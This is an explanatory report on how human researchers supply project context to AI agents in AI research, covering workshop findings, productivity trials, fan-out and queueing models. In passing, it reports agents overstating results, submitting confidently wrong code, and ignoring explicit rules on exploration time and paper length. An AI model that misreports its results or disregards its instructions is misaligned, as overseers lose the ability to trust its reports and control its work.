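# Humans as carriers of project context in partially automated AI research

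## How people and agents divide the work of AI research

In partially automated AI research, AI systems do part of the work and people do the rest. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop held in July 2025, found that the leading AI companies already use their own best models, often before public release, to help build the next ones. Much of that help now comes from agents, AI systems that carry out written tasks on a computer without a person approving each step.

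People still hold most of the *project context*, which is the knowledge about a particular project, beyond general skill, that someone needs to decide well what to do next. The person who stores that knowledge and supplies it to agents as they need it is the *context carrier*. Agents are called *short-horizon agents* if they carry out bounded tasks by themselves but build up no knowledge of the project from one task to the next. A company can run as many agents as it can pay for, but each context carrier has only so many working hours in a day. How much faster research can go under those conditions is disputed.

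### A week in one project

In a hypothetical case, a researcher at an AI company has spent eight months on a training method that should need less computing power because it lets a model learn from its failed attempts at a problem as well as its successes. She has learned that the method works on small models but falters on medium-sized ones, and she suspects the cause is how it weights old attempts.

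On Monday the researcher writes briefs for three agents. One will rewrite the weighting code, another will rerun an old comparison with corrected settings, and the third will search the logs of forty past runs for the point where training goes wrong. Each brief takes her about half an hour, mostly because she has to write down things she has never needed to put into words, such as which of two nearly identical datasets to use, or that every score from before March came from a faulty script.

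That afternoon, the agent searching the logs finds that eleven of the forty runs have no recorded settings and asks the researcher whether to drop them. She keeps them because she remembers that a colleague started them by hand before a deadline and that several are among the most informative.

On Wednesday the agent returns the comparison with a chart, an 8% saving in computing power and a recommendation to try the method on the company's largest model. She doesn't believe the result, because the same gain appeared in February and vanished once someone tuned the older method properly. She sends the agent back to do that tuning, and by Thursday the saving is 2%. The log search, which she nearly left out, is more useful. It shows that training goes wrong at the same stage in every middle-sized run. On Friday she drops the weighting idea, argues with her manager for a larger share of the company's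 chips, and drafts the next set of briefs. The agents that start on Monday will have only the code, the logs and whatever she has written down.

AI research runs from choosing a question through designing, coding, running and analysing an experiment to reporting the results. Nobody has good data on how researchers divide their time among these activities. As a rough guide, Toner and colleagues separate the tasks of research scientists (hypotheses, experimental design, priorities, allocating computing power) from those of research engineers (code, monitoring, bugs, efficiency, datasets). They also rank the work roughly by how hard it looks to automate, starting with engineering as the easiest, followed by conducting experiments, proposing them, and finally strategy and leadership. In July 2025, AI helped most with engineering, and they knew of no benchmarks for proposing experiments or for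 strategy and leadership.

In the invented week, the agents wrote the code, ran the experiments, and made a first pass at the analysis and the write-up. Analysis doesn't fit this division neatly. A stranger to the project could not easily have found the error in the 8% report, but someone who remembered what happened in February could spot it at once.

### Agents and time horizons

An agent consists of a language model running in a loop with access to tools. The model takes in the task, produces an action such as editing a file or starting a program, takes in the result, and continues until it finishes or gets stuck. It can draw only on its training, which ended before the task began, and on its context window, the stretch of text it can take in at once. The context window holds the brief, the files the agent has opened and the record of its actions. Toner and colleagues contrast people,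 who learn continuously from their work, with AI systems, which have no comparable way to accumulate information or skills over time. Saved notes help, but somebody or something has to decide what goes into them.

Agents are usually measured by their *time horizon*, the length of task they can complete at a stated success rate, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, set out the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR paid skilled people to attempt 170 tasks, ranging from a few seconds to eight hours, and averaged the times of those who succeeded. It then gave the same tasks to twelve models and estimated how the chance of success changes with task length. A model's 50% time horizon is the length at which it succeeds half the time. For example, a model with a 50% horizon of eight hours has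 even odds of completing a task that takes a skilled person eight hours, though the model may finish much sooner.

The 50% time horizon depends heavily on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (April 2026) estimated that the horizon on easy-to-check software engineering work was around 20 times the horizon on METR's tasks. Its author had expected it to be about four times as long. On tasks picked at random from inside AI companies, the horizon was shorter than on METR's tasks.

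An agent can also have a long time horizon by METR's measure and still be a short-horizon agent in the sense used here, because METR's measure concerns one task at a time. An agent that could do a month's work as a single task, but began the next month's work with no context from the first, would score very well and still need a context carrier.

### Assistance, direction and autonomy

People and AI systems can divide a project in at least three ways. Under *assistance*, the researcher does the work and asks an AI system for pieces of it, such as a function, an explanation of an error, or a summary of a paper. One machine learning researcher told the workshop that on well-chosen tasks, models could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours.

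Under *direction*, one person hands whole tasks to several agents, and her work consists of briefing, answering, judging and choosing, as in the invented week. Another workshop participant, who works at a frontier company, described using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have built himself.

Under *autonomy*, the AI system runs the project, picking the questions, keeping track of what has happened and deciding when to stop. OpenAI has announced a goal of building a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, with a less independent "research intern" as an earlier step.

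The boundaries between assistance, direction and autonomy are loose, and the same person may use a model as an assistant in the morning and direct five agents after lunch. This report focuses on direction because it is the only one of the three in which the agents' output can grow very large while every project still depends on a person's memory. Under assistance the human does most of the work, and under autonomy the project doesn't depend on any human's memory.

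### The exchange under Newman's post

The dispute over how far direction can go took a clear form in January 2025, in the comments under a blog post by the software engineer Steve Newman. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* (Newman, 2025) discusses how to tell whether artificial general intelligence is close, and sketches a slow scenario and a fast one. In the slow scenario, AI companies use AI wherever they can, but it makes the people looking for new ideas only twice as fast, because neatly packaged problems are only part of their job.

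Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considered a larger figure. He gave about a 20% chance that by January 2027 AI would do most of a research engineer's job at an AI company and raise productivity at least as much as if the staff worked ten times faster.

That tenfold figure is a *researcher uplift*, meaning that AI raises a researcher's output as much as if they did everything ten times faster. *Overall speedup* measures how much faster AI progress as a whole goes, which depends on computing power as well as labour.

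Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, objected that experiments are limited by chips and the judgement of senior researchers, not by a lack of programmers, and guessed that AI short of full generality might double the pace at most. Greenblatt answered that he was talking about the labour going into research, not about the shortage of computing power. Greenblatt (2025), in *AIs will greatly change research engineering within AI*, also kept the two apart, first estimating how much agents capable of eight-hour engineering tasks would speed up engineers, and then how much that would speed up AI progress. He thought it unlikely that such agents would bring later milestones much closer.

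Newman objected that a tenfold gain would require automating at least 90% of what researchers do, and that the last part of that 90% would consist of tasks that need taste and tacit knowledge. Greenblatt doubted that a tenfold gain would require so much automation. Suppose researchers split their time between two equally good lines of work, and AI speeds up one thirtyfold and does nothing for the other. They could all move to the first line and gain more than tenfold, if returns there did not diminish too quickly.

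Greenblatt also thought the context problem was smaller than it looked. If a company trained a model on its own code and infrastructure, the model would lack only the knowledge specific to a project. In a week's task, an agent might write fewer than 20,000 lines, counting revisions and commands. At about ten tokens (fragments of a word or so) per line, that is under 200,000 tokens, and the agent might read not much more than that. The total would fit in a context window of a million tokens, which holds more than six books. He granted that models might not use their context windows as well as people use long-term memory.

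Newman asked whether generating tasks and evaluating results would overwhelm the senior person. He had managed junior developers who made more work for him than they saved. They were competent but didn't understand the situation well enough to make good choices, and he found that understanding hard to pass on. He doubted that any team he had led alone had been more than about five times as productive as he was by himself.

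Greenblatt had had similar experiences but still thought the comparison too pessimistic. He argued that a manager would put up with more trouble from juniors who worked around the clock at ten times human speed. With so much labour available, she could reject most of their work and make the agents do more of the work of understanding the project. She could also train one agent thoroughly and then copy it. He estimated that 50 copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model of the time, each active a quarter of the day, would cost about $400,000 a year, comparable to a salary. Newman conceded that research might tolerate mediocre code better than the commercial software he knew, where such code causes trouble for years, because an experiment only has to show whether an idea has promise.

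Neither of them had measurements, and they were partly answering different questions. Greenblatt's calculation covers what an agent reads and writes during a week's task. Newman was worried about what somebody has to know to set the right task and recognise a bad result, which in the invented project is eight months of history. Whether a context window could also hold that history depends on how it is recorded. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* estimates that a million tokens hold only half an hour of computer work recorded as screenshots, and that eight months would need about 10 billion. If text and audio are enough, around 40 million tokens might hold several months of experience, though only the parts that somebody said or typed.

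Newman, writing as snewman, took a stronger position in an earlier discussion, where he said he did not think an AI system could complete a week-long software project without long-term memory. The results Redwood Research reported in 2026 are strong evidence against this for software that is easy to check. They are much weaker evidence about the researcher's work on Wednesday, when the hard part was knowing that the check itself was flawed.

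### Patel's argument from learning on the job

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised a similar worry after using language models to help produce his show. By June 2025 he had spent over a hundred hours trying them on jobs such as tidying transcripts and picking clips, and he rated them five out of ten at tasks that should have suited them perfectly. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) argued that people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements as they practise, more than because of their raw intelligence. In his view, a model stays roughly as good at the job as it was on the first day.

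He compares this to a saxophone lesson in which the teacher sends each student away after the first mistake and writes notes for the next one. The next student has to play from the notes alone, and no notes would be good enough for that.

Patel did see models improve within a session. When he wrote an essay with one, its suggestions became useful after about four paragraphs of correction, but the improvement was lost when the session ended. Session summaries preserved only part of it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would sometimes undo an optimisation they had worked hard on because the summary of the earlier session left out the reason for it.

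This is one person's experience with the models of early 2025, mostly in editing, and Patel thought written summaries would work better in software engineering, where so much is already text. The undone optimisation applies most directly to research. The code survived without the reason for it, and an eight-month-old project contains many decisions whose reasons nobody wrote down.

Patel did not think the weakness was permanent. He gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person in any white-collar work by 2032, and he expected the models' value to jump once they could.

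### How large a speedup, and for how long

These arguments raise two questions. How large is the speedup while people still have to carry the context? And is the limit on that speedup permanent, or will it end once research gives agents the ability they lack?

The second question looks circular, because the research that would remove the limit is itself AI research, which agents help speed up. In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel called it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's learning abilities would solve a problem that people had failed to solve for most of a century. He had become somewhat less sceptical by the time he debated Greenblatt in 2026, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt*. Greenblatt said there that AI systems could already match mediocre machine learning researchers, though he thought this was not very helpful,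 and that they lacked taste and intuition about the details of experiments. He expected full automation of AI research around 2030 or 2031, followed by perhaps four or five years' worth of progress in a single year. Patel wrote that Greenblatt had made "a pretty good case" that such a speedup was plausible.

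## What project context is and how much it is worth

Newman, Greenblatt and Patel were arguing about knowledge that even an able newcomer to a project lacks. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR defined this context for single tasks as information that experienced employees use to complete a task but that the task description leaves out and most outside experts don't have. For example, when a software package has a bug, its maintainer can guess at the cause from earlier bugs, find the right place in the code quickly, and tell whether the organisation would want a quick patch or a thorough repair.

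Project context is broader than this, because it includes what someone needs to choose the next task as well as to finish the current one.

### What it consists of

Project context has at least five parts. The most familiar is the reasons for past decisions. Programmers save changes to their code as commits. *Lore* (2026), a proposal for fuller commit messages, points out that a commit keeps the change but loses the alternatives the programmer rejected and the reasons for rejecting them. In the invented project on training methods, the code might cap the weight given to old attempts, but only the researcher knows that she added the cap after a run collapsed and picked the number in a hurry.

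Abandoned attempts leave even fewer traces, because teams tend to delete code that didn't work. The gain that vanished in February is an example.

The status of running experiments can change overnight. Someone has to know which of this week's runs are serious tests and which ones people forgot to stop.

Projects also have their own standards for results. A team might ignore any saving below 3% because identical runs differ by that much, or insist on testing at two model sizes because an earlier finding at one size did not hold at the other.

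Finally, someone has to know who knows what. A colleague who started several runs by hand before a deadline may be the only person who knows which settings those runs used. *Rasoi* (2026), a study of diagrams that help people review agents' changes to code, observes that in many software teams a few people carry the "big picture" in their heads. The computer scientist Peter Naur went further and held that a program is essentially a theory in its makers' heads, but this report does not rely on that stronger claim.

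How an agent could get this context depends partly on whether it is written down. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026), a paper on software assurance, distinguishes implicit context, which someone could in principle infer from other records, from tacit context, which nobody has documented and which people often can't put into words. With enough time and access to old messages and logs, an agent could recover much of the implicit context, but it would have to get tacit context from a person or by redoing the work.

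Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, interviewed 20 people who build coding agents and surveyed 80. Interviewees described conventions and reasons for design decisions that colleagues passed on only by word of mouth. A developer confused by a piece of code can ask whoever wrote it, and one interviewee complained that the model cannot. Some teams now have their agents stop and ask a person rather than guess, and about 84% of survey respondents rated this practice effective. But it helps only when the agent notices that it is missing something. *PRAXIS* (2026), which tests a way of supplying unwritten knowledge to coding agents, describes an agent that finished with full confidence and submitted well-formed code that failed every test.

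### Skill, taste and the context window

General skill remains useful when a person moves to another project, while most project context does not. This distinction doesn't depend on whether the knowledge is written down. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), AI models hold the knowledge found in papers and textbooks but lack the craft that lets a scientist get a cell line to grow. That craft is unwritten, but it is still general skill because the scientist could use it in another laboratory. Scientists can pass some of it to agents in short instruction files, and one such file can serve many projects, whereas a file of project context serves only one and goes out of date.

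Research taste is harder to separate from context. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines it broadly, as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. Here it means judging which experiments are worth running. Someone with excellent taste who joined the invented project on Monday might well propose the comparison that failed in February, because it was a good idea. Someone with poor taste who remembered everything about the project would not repeat that comparison, but would make other mistakes in choosing experiments.

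Some evidence suggests that extra context does not supply taste. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals by AI agents with what human researchers in the same areas went on to do, and the agents fell well short. Giving the agents richer information about the field changed how widely their ideas ranged far more than how closely they followed human research. This information was about a field rather than a single project, so the result bears only indirectly on the value of project context. In a smaller test, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, matched the researchers' choice on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for another human researcher. The researchers judged written proposals with no project history behind them,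 so missing project context can't explain much of the gap.

Greenblatt's calculation showed that a week's work might fit in the context window, but a large window can't supply project context that nobody has written down, and it may not help much even with what has been. Builders interviewed by Lyu and colleagues found that loading more of a project's files did not supply the missing context and could obscure the important information. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) cites a controlled evaluation of the instruction files that many projects now keep for agents. The files did not generally raise the success rate, and they increased running costs by about a fifth. The paper's own opinion is that agents need a small, up-to-date set of facts they can't work out from the code, such as which approach the team has already rejected or which part of the system is only a prototype.

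### The new hire and the returning veteran

An expert hired yesterday may have more skill and better taste than anyone else on the project and still have none of its context. She might finish a well-specified task sooner than her colleagues would, but if asked what the project should do next, she would probably suggest something sensible that has already been done. METR estimates that new hires begin to complete their onboarding and become useful after about a month, and cites a range from a few weeks to more than a year. A short-horizon agent is in the new hire's position at the start of every task, whereas the new hire gains context over time.

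An experienced team member who returns after six months away still knows why the team built things as it did, what failed before he left and roughly what counts as a convincing result. He doesn't know what is running now or what his colleagues decided while he was gone. An afternoon of questions might fill most of these gaps, because he knows what to ask and whom. Until then, he could make a poor decision even though he has most of the project's context.

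Some of what he remembers will also be wrong by now, and he can't tell which parts. The team may have changed the standard a result must meet, or fixed the fault that ruled out an approach he liked. Written notes also become outdated as the system they describe changes. So an agent with a complete project archive would be better placed than the new hire, but it would still need someone or something to keep the archive up to date.

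### Maintainers against contractors

The best available measure of how much working time context saves comes from a side experiment in METR's time-horizon research. METR took five issues (requests for a fix or a change) from one of its own code repositories. These were real work for its staff and had not been filtered to be easy to check. METR recorded how long the repository's maintainers took and paid outside contractors to attempt the same work. Maintainers then gave each solution a score of 1 if the code could be merged as it stood, 0.75 if it had minor blemishes, 0.25 if it needed changes before merging, and 0 if it needed a fundamental rewrite. METR has times from both groups for four pieces of work.

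| Work | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Extra time | Contractor's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair a plotting step that stopped with a missing-file error | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 76 min | 1 |
| Change how a statistical procedure weights its data | 20 min | 113 min | about 5.5 | 93 min | 0.25 |
| One half of an issue that contained two separate jobs (slightly altered for the contractor) | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 64 min | 1 |
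| Add simple comments across ten files | 5 min | 93 min | about 18.5 | 88 min | 0.75 |

METR summarises this as contractors taking 5 to 18 times as long. The ratio doesn't measure context alone, because the contractors also lacked some general knowledge. They had to look up DVC (a tool for tracking data) and remind themselves what bootstrapping (a standard statistical method) meant. The ratio also comes from only four tasks.

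The extra time varies much less than the ratio. It ranges from 64 to 93 minutes, with an average of 80, whether the maintainer needed five minutes or twenty. We would expect this if outsiders needed a roughly fixed amount of time to learn the project. An extra 80 minutes would make a five-minute task take an outsider 17 times as long, but an eight-hour task less than 1.2 times as long.

METR found a similar pattern when it checked SWE-bench Verified, a public collection of software fixes. Annotators had estimated how long each fix would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. Four fixes that they estimated at under 15 minutes took METR's contractors 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Two that they estimated at one to four hours took two to three hours.

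Outsiders are probably at a greater disadvantage in research. A single fix needs a little context once, while a long project needs it at every decision, so an outsider might keep losing time. But even a fixed delay at the start would matter for short-horizon agents. A contractor who took on a second issue in the same repository would already know the code, whereas an agent that retained nothing would have to learn it again, though it reads much faster than she does.

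How to read a time horizon also depends on whether newcomers need a fixed amount of extra time or a multiple of an insider's time. METR ran three 2024 models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, on the same issues, and their success rates were consistent with the contractors' times but not with the maintainers'. An agent with an eight-hour horizon therefore succeeds half the time on tasks that take a newcomer eight hours. Those tasks would take an insider six hours and forty minutes if newcomers need a fixed 80 extra minutes, but half an hour if they take sixteen times as long. Four tasks are too few to show which is closer.

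Adding the comments took a maintainer less than five minutes, but the models never fully succeeded in about 30 attempts. Unlike the contractors, the models knew the tools and techniques. METR's impression was that they struggled with the wider setting of a real codebase. Their failures are better evidence about context than the contractors' times, because ignorance of the tools can't explain them, though the many other weaknesses of models from that period might.

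Insiders were also better judges. When different maintainers scored the same solutions, their scores correlated at 88 to 91%, against 50 to 60% for contractors. Maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes per solution, and contractors took 8. Insiders' better judgment may be the more important finding for research. Remembering February saved the researcher in the invented week little time, but it kept her from starting an expensive run on the company's largest model because of a false result.

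### What AI tools added for people who had the context

If not knowing a project hinders newcomers so much, an AI tool that starts every task without that knowledge might do little for an expert on the project. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a randomised trial for METR that seemed to support this. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and for nearly all of them a simulated coin flip decided whether AI tools were allowed. When AI was allowed, the developers usually used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI features, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

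The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the 19% slowdown and found evidence for five. Two of these concern context: the developers knew their projects very well, and much of what they knew was undocumented. The slowdown was larger on tasks where developers reported a lot of experience or little need to look things up. One developer said that AI behaved like a new contributor. Another explained that the model lacked information about what data would pass through the code, and so had no basis for keeping a line that older versions needed. These remarks are plausible but anecdotal. The trial varied the tools but not the developers' knowledge, so it doesn't show how much of the slowdown came from missing context and how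 much from the other three causes. Those were overconfidence in AI, the size of the projects (over a million lines of code on average) and the AI's unreliability (developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions).

That result is now out of date. In February 2026, METR (2026) reported on a second trial, with newer tools, that began in August 2025. Among ten developers who returned from the first trial, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. Among 47 new recruits, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

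METR considers even these figures unreliable and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One avoided submitting tasks that would take him two hours with AI but twenty by hand. METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably also discouraged people from taking part. It thinks AI probably was speeding these developers up by early 2026, but that its data are only very weak evidence of how much.

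METR estimated a larger gain from AI tools for returning developers than for new recruits, who came partly from smaller and younger projects. If deep knowledge of a project still made AI tools useless, the returning developers should have gained less. The intervals overlap too much for this to be strong evidence, but the 2025 slowdown is no longer a good reason to think that people with a lot of project context can't benefit from agents that lack it.

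### Which failures are failures of context

An agent's failure is a failure of context if telling the agent a fact about the project would have prevented it. The 8% saving is an example, since one sentence about February would have prevented the mistake. But a very careful newcomer might have tuned the older method anyway, so skill can sometimes make up for missing context.

Jaffe and Sherburn's TasteVal shows what agents can do when they need almost no project context. It has eight self-contained research tasks, written from scratch, on topics such as choosing training data and fine-tuning models. The model being tested only proposes and interprets experiments, while the same separate coding agent runs them and reports back in every attempt. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on a single H100 chip and at most 120 hours of wall-clock time. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts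 who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and paid them to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. At least two experts attempted each task without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments, and the best attempt became the standard for comparison.

The main measure compares how much computing the expert and the model need to reach the same score. If the expert needed 40 hours of computing and the model needed 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, reached 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

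So a model can choose experiments more efficiently than good researchers when neither has any history with the problem. TasteVal doesn't test the choice of problem, or whether a model would keep this advantage over a researcher eight months into her own project. Models did build on earlier results within a single attempt. Claude Fable 5.1 was still improving its solution after 30 hours of computing in 43% of its runs, compared with 21% for the older GPT-5.

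The strongest experts worked out one of the project's standards for themselves. They began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run gain smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run and did not have this standard.

Jaffe and Sherburn also rewrote four tasks to withhold from the model both the scoring method and any scores along the way. The multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.057. This comes close to isolating one part of project context, the standard a result must meet, and puts its value at roughly a factor of two in computing. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant, and the change removed feedback as well as information about the scoring. The comparison also disadvantages the models, because the experts had done the ordinary version of the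 tasks.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents something closer to a whole project. They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect a change in the nature of the data going into a certain kind of model. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 of model usage, chips for experiments and full access to the web. The papers' original authors then graded its work as they would a conference submission.

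The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. The authors still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. David Africa, reviewing the personas paper, called the experiments and methods "bizarre" and thought the results came from choices made after the fact. Viet Nguyen objected that the other agent had concluded that no signal could work after trying a few that failed. Both reviewers found the writing hard to follow. The agents had also relied on small, artificial or hand-picked data.

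The agents had the relevant facts but showed poor judgement in using them, so better information about the project would probably not have saved these papers. The authors noticed that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas, so the two groups seem to have started from about the same place, but they handled failure differently. The personas agent planned about 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. The other agent discarded six approaches within fourteen hours, based on weak tests, and never resumed its search, although it had more than a hundred hours left. AI reviewers told the agents about many of the flaws that the human experts later raised, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

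Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* gives a more successful example of how far an agent can get at the start. The microbiologist José Penadés described a problem to Co-Scientist, the company's research agent. Within two days, its top-ranked explanation was the one his team had taken most of a decade to work out and had not published. Project context may have helped without anyone noticing, since a person who has spent years on a problem knows how to state it.

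One failure that Kirgis and colleagues describe does look like a failure to hold context. Early in the run, the agents acknowledged explicit rules about exploration time and paper length, but they later ignored them. Kirgis and colleagues attribute this to information lost when the software condenses an agent's record of its own work to make room for more.

The study covers two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were reading, and several of the study's leaders disclose that they are publicly sceptical that runaway AI progress is near. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, tested on one of the same questions, failed in much the same ways. More important here, the agents had no human to carry project context. The researchers deliberately gave no hints about promising paths, and nobody stepped in after five hours to say that it was too soon to stop exploring. The result is therefore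 much stronger evidence against agents working alone than against agents working under human direction.

Both studies also used Opus 4.8. Its multiplier on TasteVal was 0.84, close to that of the best experts, but it produced two papers that reviewers rejected without hesitation. Since the model was the same, the difference must come mostly from the work. TasteVal supplied a fixed problem and a clean score, while the papers required the agent to decide what would count as an answer and when to start over.

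A software fault in the study by Kirgis and colleagues came close to testing memory directly. It repeatedly forced the agents to restart with only their project files and a short note about the error, so they lost accumulated context each time. One agent restarted 14 times and the other five, with no visible difference in the quality of their papers. But both papers were poor, so any effect would have been hard to see. A better test would give agents a project that people had been running for months, and include its history in only some of the attempts.

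## How many agents one person can direct

A context carrier could have told the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study to keep exploring, but only after reading enough of their work to notice that they had stopped too soon. While she read, any other agents she was directing would have had to work without her guidance. An agent's *interaction time* is the human time it takes up per task. *Fan-out* is the number of agents one person can keep usefully busy at once, and it depends on how long an agent can run alone relative to its interaction time.

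### Where the time goes

For most tasks, the context carrier goes through the same steps as the researcher in the invented week. She recalls the state of the project, writes a brief, answers the agent's questions while it works, and checks the result, sometimes sending the agent back to do more work. Then she integrates the result, by merging it if it is code or by changing what the project does next if it is an experiment. Finally she switches to another agent and has to remember what she asked it to do and why.

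Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), divided the work of directing several robots in much the same way. The operator looks over all the robots, picks the one that most needs help, recalls its task, decides what it should do next, and gives the command. In their experience, giving the command was a small part of the work. If the same holds for AI agents, faster ways of entering instructions will save a researcher little work, and a reminder of each agent's status might save her more.

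Interaction time is hard to measure because most of it happens in the operator's head. Olsen and Wood inferred it from how long robots stayed active after a command and how many were active at once.

### The fan-out formula

The formula comes from research on robots for jobs such as search and rescue. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), considered a robot that needs attention for a while, runs alone for a while, and then needs attention again. The number of robots one person can serve is the length of that whole cycle divided by the part of it that takes up the person's time:

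fan-out = (unattended running time + interaction time) / interaction time = unattended running time / interaction time + 1

Suppose an agent runs for 45 minutes and then needs 15 minutes of attention. While it runs, the researcher can attend to three others, so her fan-out is 4. If switching between agents takes her another 10 minutes per task, interaction time rises to 25 minutes and fan-out drops to 2.8. The table adds two cases with longer tasks and shows how many tasks she finishes in an hour if she does nothing else.

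| Unattended running time | Interaction time | Fan-out | Tasks finished per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 min | 15 min | 4 | 4 |
| 45 min | 25 min | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 6 hours | 15 min | 25 | 4 |
| 6 hours | 90 min | 5 | 0.67 |

Agents that can work for six hours on 15 minutes of attention would let her direct 25 at once. But six hours of work usually leaves more to check than 45 minutes. If checking brings interaction time up to 90 minutes, she could direct only 5, barely more than with the short tasks.

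The last column matters because the researcher wants more useful work per minute of her attention, not a high fan-out in itself. If agents became three times as fast and finished the 45-minute task in 15 minutes, fan-out would drop from 4 to 2, but she would still finish four tasks an hour, with half as many agents. Olsen and Goodrich make the converse point that slowing a robot down lets its operator ignore it for longer.

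Olsen and Wood also explain why more autonomy may not help. A robot that accepted a description of the world and its goal in formal logic might run alone for a very long time, but writing the description could take the operator more time than the autonomy saved. Briefing an agent for a six-hour research task poses a similar problem if the researcher must foresee every question the agent would otherwise have asked. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) models the human time for specifying, verifying and correcting work as proportional to the size of the task. Fan-out would then not rise as tasks got longer, though better agents could still reduce the human time needed for each unit of work. The paper models what people who use coding agents often report, but does not measure it. Olsen and Wood point out that smarter robots also reduce interaction time by taking over some of the problem-solving,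 which is a reason to expect fan-out to rise.

Unattended running time is also easy to overestimate. Olsen and Goodrich count only the time until the robot's performance falls below an acceptable level, which may be long before the robot stops. In their example, a robot moves quickly towards its target but into a dead end, so it seems to be doing well while its position gets worse. A research agent can likewise spend hours producing tidy charts of a comparison that was wrong from the start.

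Olsen and Wood found a related error in their own first method, which put simulated robots in random places and timed how long each ran before getting stuck. These times were much longer than users actually left the robots alone, partly because users saw dead ends coming and stepped in early, and partly because they didn't trust the robots and gave them shorter goals. The same caution applies to time horizons, because people with a project at stake may not leave an agent alone until it finishes, even if it can complete an eight-hour task half the time.

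Sometimes there is too little useful work to occupy all the agents a person could direct. Olsen and Goodrich call this task saturation. For example, a third robot adds nothing if there are only two targets to find. Similarly, a research project may have only a few experiments worth running in a given week, because the rest depend on how those turn out or because the chips are busy.

### Waiting in line

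The formula assumes that each agent needs attention just as the researcher becomes free. In practice, two agents finish within a minute of each other and one waits, and later all four are running and she has nothing to check. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, treat the time a robot can be left alone as time the operator may spend on other robots, but this helps only if another robot needs attention then.

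Queueing theory has a standard model for this, usually described as several machines and one repairer. The next table applies it to the first example, with running times that average 45 minutes and attention times that average 15. Both vary at random (in the usual version, they are exponentially distributed).

| Agents | Tasks finished per hour | Average wait before she gets to an agent | Share of time an agent is running |
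|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 | 4 min | 71% |
| 4 | 3.2 | 16 min | 60% |
| 8 | 4.0 | 1 hour | 37% |
| 15 | 4.0 | 2 hours 45 min | 20% |

With four agents, the number the formula gives, she finishes 3.2 tasks an hour instead of 4, because about a fifth of the time no agent needs her. With eight agents she finishes nearly 4 an hour, but the average wait is an hour. Adding more agents beyond eight lengthens the wait and barely increases her output.

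Even this overstates the benefit of using many agents, because it holds interaction time fixed. Olsen and Wood expected interaction time to grow with the number of robots, because the operator has more to look over and more situations to recall. Olsen and Goodrich add that people can keep only a limited amount in working memory. If using eight agents raised interaction time from 15 minutes to 20, the researcher could finish at most three tasks an hour, fewer than she finished with four agents. The model also treats the tasks as independent, but when one agent's result changes what another should be doing, she has to deal with both.

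### What Anthropic found in its own workforce

The most detailed account of people directing agents inside an AI company is *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), which the company published in October. The study draws on employment records, logs of AI use, measures of output for different jobs, staff surveys, patterns of communication on Slack, calendars and interviewers' scorecards for job candidates, along with interviews with 17 employees. (It also found that junior people make up a shrinking share of technical hires.)

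Agents' working hours first exceeded employees' in March 2026, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news report on the study. That count included agents that run without anyone steering them. By August, interactive agents alone, which employees start and direct themselves, worked six hours for every hour those employees worked. In the research organisation, they worked 19 hours for every employee hour, according to PyTorchKR's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary that sets out the study's methods.

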